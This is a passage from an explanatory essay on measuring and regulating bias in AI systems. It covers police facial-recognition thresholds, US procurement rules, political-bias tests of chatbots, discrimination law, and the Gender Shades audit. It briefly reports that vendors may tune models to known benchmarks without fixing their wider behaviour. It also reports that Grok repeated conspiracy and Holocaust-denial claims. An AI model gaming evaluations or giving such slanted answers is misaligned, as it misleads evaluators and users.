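Besides changing the threshold, the police could have switched to a newer version of the software. They were using one from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had updated it several times since.

The Home Office chose to replace the Cognitec software with software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory also tested the Idemia software. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, it found the right person every time and returned no false matches for any group. These are laboratory results. The Cognitec software also returned no false matches at its strictest setting, but it missed some people at that setting.

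Police kept using the old software after the new software was bought. Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* records that when a member of the House of Lords said the police should stop using the flawed algorithm until it improved, the minister replied that facial recognition was useful "in the meantime". In March, Jones said in a further answer, *Police* (2026), that forces would test the new system in the coming months before any decision on a wider rollout. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live facial recognition cameras, a separate technology, after a study found that they were significantly more likely to pick out Black people, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

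Better software could still leave the police with the same choice. Jones explained that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The government says the new software "can be used" at settings with no significant bias. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether the police would have to use those settings. If they don't have to, forces that want more leads could ask for a lower threshold again.

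In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body might have learned of the 2024 reversal while it was happening, if forces had been required to disclose both their test results and their thresholds.

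### Wanting a bias and tolerating it

The forces knowingly went back to the more biased setting, which was a case of adverse selection. They did it because they wanted leads, and they accepted the bias as a consequence. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone wanted women or Black people to get more false matches.

One way to tell whether an organisation wants a bias or merely tolerates it is to ask whether it would switch to an equally useful system without the bias. An organisation that merely tolerates the bias would switch, while one that wants it would refuse, or would even accept worse performance to keep it. In the training objective described earlier, an organisation that wants the bias gives it a negative weight, and one that tolerates it gives it a weight of zero, or a positive weight too small to outweigh its other goals. The police chiefs' first order suggests a small positive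 weight, because they tried to reduce the bias and gave up when they saw the drawbacks.

The purchase of the Idemia software also points to tolerance, though the Home Office bought it, not the forces that complained. The rollout will be a better test. It will be harder to believe that forces only cared about leads if they resist a new system that finds suspects at least as well, or if they run it at a biased setting that produces no more correct identifications. Delay alone proves little, since replacing a national police system takes time and money.

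The employer who picks Model 3 needs bias scores to discriminate, but the police didn't. They went back to a setting they had used before anyone told them about the laboratory's results, and they would presumably have kept it if nobody had run the test. The measurement briefly led them to use a fairer setting, and it left a record of what they knew when they gave that setting up.

There appears to be no documented case of an organisation choosing a model because it was biased against a group. RightWingGPT comes closest, but its bias was political and Rozado built it as a warning. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. The police wrote down their reasons because finding suspects is a legitimate goal, but an employer who wanted to hire fewer women would have good reason not to write that down.

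## When buyers disagree about what counts as bias

The British police and their critics at least agreed that extra false matches for Black women were a bias. Buyers of language models often disagree about what political bias is, so the model that one buyer considers the most biased may be the fairest to another.

Suppose a test places three equally capable models on a scale from left to right, at −10, 0 and +10. A buyer who thinks a neutral model would score +8 will rate the third model fairest and the first most biased. A buyer who thinks neutral is −8 will rank them in the opposite order. Both can honestly say they are avoiding bias, even though each chooses the model the other considers most biased. A hiring metric has an obvious zero, even if people dispute whether equal rates are the right goal, but on a political scale the test's author decides where zero is.

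### What the US government asks of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

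The order singles out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and another that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced such images for other races. Its definition of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and concepts such as unconscious bias.

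The order's definition of DEI could cover some of what developers do to improve a bias score. In Anthropic's pronoun experiment, one instruction nearly removed the link between the model's pronouns and the real share of women in each job, and another strengthened it. A buyer worried about stereotypes might prefer the first result, while the order seems to favour the second. But the definition also includes discrimination by race or sex, so the order does not excuse a hiring model that rejects women for being women.

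In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to explain how agencies must apply the order. The memo repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product); guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

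If agencies think a use requires more information, they can request the vendor's own bias evaluations and methods, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics, and tools that compare the outputs of different models. The memo is mainly about checking that a model complies, but a footnote allows agencies to use the disclosures when judging competing offers, if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. So an agency could rank models by political bias and use the ranking to help decide which one to buy, much as the employer did with three hiring models. The memo doesn't choose a metric or set a pass mark.

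### How the Energy Department applies it

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy did so in a May 8 letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which supplies a contract clause. Under the clause, a system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and confirm every year that the system still complies. If the contractor doesn't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

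The clause is vague about who writes the test. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that either side chooses the questions. The letter's guidance to officials mentions independent testing, but under the clause the contractor runs the evaluations and gives the government a summary on request. The clause also doesn't cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, though the letter promises further guidance on those.

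### Removing a slant or rewarding one

The government argues that ideological slants make answers less accurate, and that it shouldn't spend public money on models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. There is evidence of such a slant. Rozado's tests mostly placed ChatGPT on the left, and OpenAI's own evaluation, described below, found that emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than conservative ones did. The order applies only to what the government buys, and its neutrality principle, as written, forbids a slant to the right as much as one to the left.

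Critics doubt that agencies will enforce it that way. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) supports the stated principles but objects that vendors evaluate themselves. Companies can tune a model to do well on a known benchmark without fixing how it behaves elsewhere. User complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down.

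Hickok also argues that existing contracts get a "free pass". This is a little too strong, since the memo tells agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. But a long contract could run for a year or more without the new terms. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025.

A more serious worry is that the rule could reward a slant the government likes. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A vendor might reasonably conclude that leaning slightly right was safer than leaning slightly left. Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using 'biased' AI* reports that some experts see a danger to free speech in weeding out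 models whose answers conflict with the administration's policies.

The critics' main evidence is Grok. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation complained to the budget office that Grok had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points of Holocaust deniers. Hickok reports that the administration went on expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform that more than three million people can access. (The memo exempts national security systems, which may cover part of that use.)

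This looks like uneven enforcement, but it doesn't show that any agency chose Grok for its politics. Price may have mattered more, since xAI charged each agency 42 cents. The government's motives would be easier to judge if it published each model's scores and the complaints it acted on.

### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test compares a model's answers to the same request from opposite political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The pairs cover nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

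The model answers each prompt separately. A second model, the grader, then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. If one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores badly. The even-handedness score is roughly the share of pairs that pass. The grader also records how often the model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses to answer.

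The test doesn't require deciding where the political centre is, because it compares the model only with itself. However, it assumes that both sides deserve equally strong answers. Where the evidence clearly favours one side, a truthful model may give that side better support and score lower as a result. The government's two principles can conflict in the same way.

Anthropic tested six models in November 2025.

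| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 is clearly the most biased model in the first column, but in the second it does at least as well as Gemini, which ranked first for even-handedness. A buyer who thinks a persuasive essay should mention the other side's case would rank these models differently from one who thinks it should just persuade.

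The comparison wasn't quite like for like because Anthropic ran its own models with their public system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tells Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the result. An agency that builds its own service on Claude may not use those instructions, so its version could score differently.

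Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check its grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The two AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which an answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a better argument, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as fair.

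### What the newer scores can and can't show

Anthropic's scores have since risen. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from treating the two political sides more equally when users asked for funny political stories or asked the model to persuade them. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the gain didn't come from refusing both sides more often.

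At this level, the average can still hide a strong bias on a few subjects. If the 1,350 pairs are spread evenly, each topic has nine, so a model could fail every pair on abortion and immigration and still score 98.7%. The percentage also doesn't show which side a model favours. Two models could each fail 10 pairs in 100, with one favouring the left in all ten and the other favouring each side in five.

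In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) compares these scores with a small outside test. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two graders, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, came from other companies. Qwen passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs of mirrored prompts and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and Gemini passed each model on 35.

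These results are compatible with a rate of 99%, but also with noticeably lower rates. A model that is even-handed 95% of the time would pass all 36 pairs about one time in six. The outside test is better at catching a large imbalance in a single pair. When the site repeated one pair ten times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour seven times and the Democratic version once. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, though one pair is little evidence about the model's other answers.

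OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias differently. Its test has about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, penalising the model for stating political opinions as its own, covering one side selectively, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, or refusing without good reason.

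In OpenAI's test, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, while answers to charged questions showed moderate bias. A month later, GPT-5 ranked fifth of six in Anthropic's test. The results don't conflict, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own earlier models and measured something different from what Anthropic did.

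OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate across all answers would be small even if many political answers were biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics or social issues in the week sampled. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that less than about 0.17% of political answers show signs of bias, which is still low.

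*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (Axios, 2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the public probably perceives more bias than they found. People may be overestimating the bias, or they may mean something OpenAI's test doesn't measure. A model could help both sides equally well and still favour one party's policies whenever someone asks for its own view. Questions of that kind are only one of the nine types of task in Anthropic's test.

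### What the measurements of Grok show

Grok is a well-known case of a company changing a model because people complained about its politics. The Decoder reported that an early version leaned further left than its owners might have liked, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, promised to move it closer to neutral. By November 2025, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test and almost never refused a political request.

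The early test placed Grok's own answers on a political scale, while Anthropic measured whether Grok served both sides equally well. A model could move far to the right on the first kind of test without changing on the second, so these results don't prove that xAI removed a left-wing slant. The early Grok might also have scored 96% on Anthropic's test. To measure the effect of xAI's changes, someone would need to ask both versions the same questions, several times each, with the system prompts that users had at the time.

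The 96% doesn't refute the coalition's complaint either. Anthropic's prompts were short, single requests about mainstream US disputes. A model can handle those fairly and still spread a conspiracy theory in a longer conversation or on another subject. The coalition's examples may also have come from other versions of Grok. They show that Grok sometimes gave alarming answers, but not how often.

Vendors' documents could supply some of this information, and federal agencies must now request model cards, among other documents. But Hickok reports that xAI acknowledged political bias in the Grok 4 card without giving any meaningful detail on what it did about it, and that the Grok 4.1 card doesn't contain the word "bias". An agency that received both cards would have met the memo's minimum requirement for model cards but still wouldn't know whether xAI had reduced the bias, reversed it or stopped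 reporting it.

### What outsiders need in order to dispute a score

Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", so a developer can't settle a dispute about bias by publishing a score. But it can publish enough information for others to challenge the score. The most important thing to publish is the definition of bias, so that critics can object to it directly. Someone who thinks evasive answers are fair can then see why Llama 4 scored 66% and explain why they would score it higher.

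Critics also need the prompts and the grader's instructions. Anthropic released both, so anyone can rerun its test with a different grader or system prompt. OpenAI published ten sample questions and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which is enough to understand its test but not to repeat it. However, developers can train models on published prompts, so a rise from 94% to 99% could partly reflect that training. The best check is for people with opposing politics to write new pairs of prompts on the same topics.

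Results by topic matter most to buyers who care about particular issues. Anthropic gives every topic equal weight, but suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. If developers published each topic's result, including which side got the better answer, buyers could apply their own weights. A buyer who wanted a partisan model could use these results to find one, as they already could by running the open test. The Energy Department's clause, though, requires the contractor to give a summary only to the government, so voters who suspect a slant in either direction would have no summary to check.

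## How the law treats a biased model that was chosen knowingly

An employer in the US can't lawfully choose a hiring model because it rejects women, just as a manager can't lawfully reject applicants because they are women. But someone has to prove why the employer chose the model. The employer who picked Model 3 can offer an innocent explanation, and a rejected applicant knows only that they were rejected.

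A job applicant can bring two main kinds of discrimination claim against an employer under US civil rights law. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant must show that the employer treated people differently because of a protected attribute, which usually means proving intent. In a disparate impact claim, the applicant can win without proving intent if the employer's system burdens one group more than others and the employer can't justify it.

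### Masking

Masking means hiding intentional discrimination behind data analysis. The best-known discussion of it is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), which the California Law Review published in 2016. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarises the idea for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination. An employer could search its data for an innocent-looking fact that reveals a protected attribute, then base hiring decisions on that fact.

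Deliberate discrimination through a biased model would be hard to detect. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv stopped using it because many US neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so the distance can also reveal race. Other companies kept it. A prejudiced employer could keep it to exclude Black applicants and say, correctly, that it predicts who will quit.

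Cruder discrimination is easier to prove. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a Stanford Law Review essay by Kim and Eisler, mentions iTutorGroup, whose program automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The company settled with the EEOC for $365,000. Model 3 needn't contain any such rule, or even use sex as an input.

Barocas and Selbst thought masking needed less attention than unintentional bias. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complicated and costly disguise. Bias metrics weaken their argument about cost, because an employer with a table of bias scores doesn't have to find a hidden proxy for race or sex. The rest of the argument still seems right to me, because an employer who can reject women by hand without getting caught has little incentive to use a model.

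### What a record of bias tests can prove

Suppose a lawyer obtains the employer's file on the three hiring models. It shows that the models were equally accurate, that Model 3 had the lowest impact ratio, and that the employer then chose it. This proves that the employer knew about the bias, but not that they wanted it, since they might have chosen Model 3 because it was cheaper to run.

US courts distinguish between choosing a model because of its bias and choosing it despite its bias. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that favoured veterans, nearly all of them men, for government jobs. It held that a government discriminates intentionally under the Constitution if it acts "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By that test, the British police chiefs who accepted more false matches to get more leads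 would probably not have discriminated intentionally, but the employer who chose Model 3 to keep women out would have. If the file gives no other reason for the employer's choice, a court might infer that the aim was to exclude women.

Firms have a reason not to test their models for bias, because the results can be used as evidence against them. Where a claim depends on intent, a firm that tested its model and fixed most of the bias has a record showing that it knew about the rest, while a firm that never tested can plausibly say it didn't know. Federal credit rules make the results of certain self-tests privileged if the lender takes corrective action. The privilege covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, but not an analysis of the lender's existing loan files.

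Disparate impact law, by contrast, encourages firms to test for bias, because a firm can be liable for a gap it never measured. Testing helps it find the gap before a rejected applicant does. In *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that laws against intentional discrimination miss most of the harm, because most AI systems aren't deliberately designed to discriminate.

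### A disparate impact claim in three steps

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from white people and 1,000 from Black people. The table compares its model with an alternative.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 600 | 420 | 18 points | 0.70 |
| Alternative | 560 | 460 | 10 points | 0.82 |

A rejected Black applicant first has to show that the model causes a disparity. The 18-point gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The lender can then defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will repay. If the lender succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with a smaller gap. The second model also approves 1,020 loans, and if borrowers repay them at the same rate, the lender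 will struggle to explain why it needed the first.

Kim and Eisler argue that these steps suit algorithms better than they suit human managers. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a huge class action against Walmart, partly because thousands of managers made their own decisions and the workers couldn't identify a common practice. An algorithm is a single practice, and anyone with access can run it again on altered applications. In an ongoing case against Workday, which sells hiring software, a federal court called the company's AI recommendation system a "unified policy" and in 2025 gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective claim.

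The main obstacle for applicants is a lack of information. The man who sued Workday had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time, once in less than an hour. Few applicants have that much evidence. Many don't know that an algorithm was used to assess them, and they see only their own result, so they can't calculate a gap between groups. To win at the third step, they may also need a rival model, which they would have to build without the lender's data.

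### The case for a duty to search

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes shifting the search for a less biased model to the company. If the set of good models almost always includes one that is equally accurate and less biased, a company can hardly call the biased one "necessary" without having looked for another. The company already compares many models for accuracy, so comparing their bias as well should take little extra effort. Under the proposal, a company defending its model at the second step would have to show that it had searched reasonably. The applicant could still offer a better model at the third step.

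This has some precedent. In the early 1970s, several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. The Supreme Court described the present third step in 1975, and Congress later wrote a version of it into law. Some courts still considered alternatives when judging the employer's defence. In guidelines issued in 1978, four federal agencies also told employers to make a reasonable search for alternatives.

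The duty would require a company to collect or infer people's protected attributes, test for disparities before and after deployment, look for alternatives, record why it stopped looking, and have a process for adopting the alternatives it found. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the company's resources and the size of the disparity. A company that found a fairer model and rejected it would have to explain why its business needed the more biased one, which would be very hard for the employer with Model 3.

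A dispute over the model used by Upstart, a US company that assesses borrowers with machine learning, illustrates the difficulty. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor test the model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried other combinations of inputs and training settings. It counted an alternative model as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around Upstart's own measure.

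The monitor found several less biased models that met this standard. Upstart rejected the approach, saying that a less biased model would make its lending decisions too inaccurate. The two sides reached an impasse after working on the project for most of two years, and by then Upstart had already replaced the model. Whether Upstart could have reduced bias without losing accuracy depends on whose standard of accuracy was right. One drawback of the monitor's standard is that less data means more uncertainty, so more models count as equally good.

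The paper argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions doesn't rule out a search like this, although some people think it does. According to the paper, the decision concerned the Constitution's limits on using race to decide individual cases, whereas a developer comparing two finished models doesn't decide anyone's application by race. Training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal problems, which the paper acknowledges. The simplest method, training several models without using race and picking the one with the smallest gap, may therefore be the safest legally.

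### What a court can't establish from the data

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* identifies a problem with the third step. By the time of a trial, both sides have data on the people who actually applied, but the lender had only older data when it built the model. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data. The rule would be useless to a lender, because it approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data.

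No sensible court would accept that rule, but there is no clear line between it and a complicated model that has partly memorised its data. The researchers conclude that a court has to estimate how an alternative would perform on future applicants, which it can't do from numbers alone. They suggest a reasonableness standard, under which the court would consider, among other things, whether the alternative is much more complex than the original. Accuracy is especially hard to check after deployment, because borrowers can take years to repay.

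The researchers also prove that finding a less biased model at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in the worst case. They argue that this is a poor excuse for a company not to search, because less biased models exist in most reasonable settings and the worst case is unlikely to prevent a practical search.

The records used to judge accuracy may themselves be biased. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes this argument about COMPAS, whose data record arrests rather than crimes. A fairer model can look less accurate against such records without being worse at predicting the outcome a court cares about. A defendant sued over a biased model who argues that a fairer one would be less accurate should therefore have to specify which outcome it would predict less accurately.

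### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, and most of the relevant agencies have begun to comply. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already started looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It then issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

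On June 9, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. The department mainly argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid it. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the opinion would also change what each side has to prove. An employer would only have to show that its practice was rational or helpful for a valid purpose. The applicant would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that any alternative would be equally effective.

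Other agencies followed. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases, and its *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. The government is thus dropping cases about unequal effects by race and sex while its memorandum on unbiased AI lets agencies request vendors' bias evaluations.

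The EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers list their workers by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, quote the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". This is a dual-use argument against measurement, since a company that sees too few women in its figures may start rejecting men. The risk is real, but the reports also help the agency find employers who reject women, and ending them would hide both kinds of discrimination. Kim and Eisler instead want similar reports on the outcomes of algorithmic decisions.

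The retreat affects enforcement more than it affects the statutes. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, and private plaintiffs may still sue under that law, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Claims under state law also survive. In Illinois, for example, an employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. A later administration could also withdraw the opinion.

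Courts may settle some of this. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two groups sued on October 29 to overturn parts of the CFPB's rule. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could also affect employment law.

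The employer that chose Model 3 would have trouble defending its choice even under the Justice Department's version of the law. Under the opinion, disparate impact should reach practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and choosing the most biased of three equally accurate models strongly suggests such intent. Model 1 would also be an equally effective, less biased alternative. But a private plaintiff would first have to learn that the employer had tested Model 1. Without a federal investigation, that may depend on a lawsuit surviving long enough for the employer to hand over its files. An employer that never tested would have no test results to hand over, so the federal retreat makes it safer not to test.

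### New York City's published ratios

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. They must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary with the bias scores online, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, relative to the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. But two groups could each have half their members above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1, while nearly everyone in the top tenth came from one group. An employer who interviews only the top tenth would then interview almost nobody from the other group.

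Readers often judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines. Agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, because a small employer can fall below 0.80 by chance and a large one can have a real disparity at 0.85. Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other minimum, so an employer could publish Model 3's ratio of 0.50 and keep using the model without breaking this law.

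That employer would still be subject to other discrimination laws, and the published ratio could help an applicant with the first step of a claim. The fine for not publishing is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a bad score may reasonably decide that it is cheaper not to publish.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published neither broke the law or was exempt.

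New York City hasn't done much to check whether companies comply with its audit requirement. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit of a tool they don't know exists, and the city had received two complaints in about two years.

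### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

A developer who wants to measure a racial gap needs to know, or guess, people's race. EU data protection law forbids processing data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

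The safeguards are meant to stop the data from being used for anything else. The developer must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, wouldn't work. It must then restrict reuse, limit and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An employer couldn't, for example, lawfully lend its test file to recruiters who wanted to know which applicants were Muslim.

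In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in May 2026 that restored the stricter wording. The deal also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit until December 2027.

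These safeguards protect personal data but don't limit how the developer uses the resulting bias score. A score for a whole model contains no personal details, so the developer can keep it after deleting the records used to calculate it, and then use it to pick the most biased model. That would conflict with other rules, including the Act's requirement that developers of high-risk systems take measures against bias. But Kim and Eisler point out that the Act requires some assessments before deployment and no regular reports of outcomes by group, so outsiders might not notice.

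### Committing to a search plan

A published ratio or an official assessment describes the model a company chose, but may leave out the models it rejected. Chou and colleagues warn that even disclosing the chosen model's code and training data may not show how the developer chose it. They recommend registering a plan for the model search in advance.

An employer might plan to train 20 models, keep those within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy, and deploy the one with the smallest gap between men and women. If it filed a dated copy of the plan with a regulator or auditor, choosing Model 3 over Model 1 would visibly breach the plan, and nobody would have to prove what the employer was thinking. A plan that said only "deploy the most accurate model" would be much weaker, because the employer could choose how to measure accuracy after seeing the results. The auditor would also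 need the scores of all 20 models.

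## Evidence that measuring bias has reduced it

A duty to measure bias is worthwhile only if measuring it helps reduce it. For that to happen, someone has to find a gap between groups, the people who control the system have to learn of it and act, the gap has to shrink, and the people it harmed have to end up better off. New York City's audit law often fails at an early step because few employers publish their impact ratios. There is fairly good evidence that gaps shrink on the tests that revealed them, but much weaker evidence that people are treated better.

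### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017, several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the versions from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three had published accuracy figures for this task on existing sets of test photographs.

Such figures might not have revealed much anyway. One US government dataset covered 500 people, and only 22 of them (4.4%) were women with darker skin. A program could have misclassified all 22 and still been right about 95.6% of the people.

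Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held many seats and where the population was mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker" halves.

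All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by sex alone would have hidden much of this gap, since IBM's error rate for all women was 20.3%. Poor photographs from some countries could have explained part of the gap, so the researchers also analyzed South Africa separately, where the photographs were good and skin types varied. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were still between 23.8% and 36.0%.

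The companies privately received the results in December 2017, in a version of the paper that didn't name them. The version that named them came out in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

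| Company | All errors, 2017 | All errors, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
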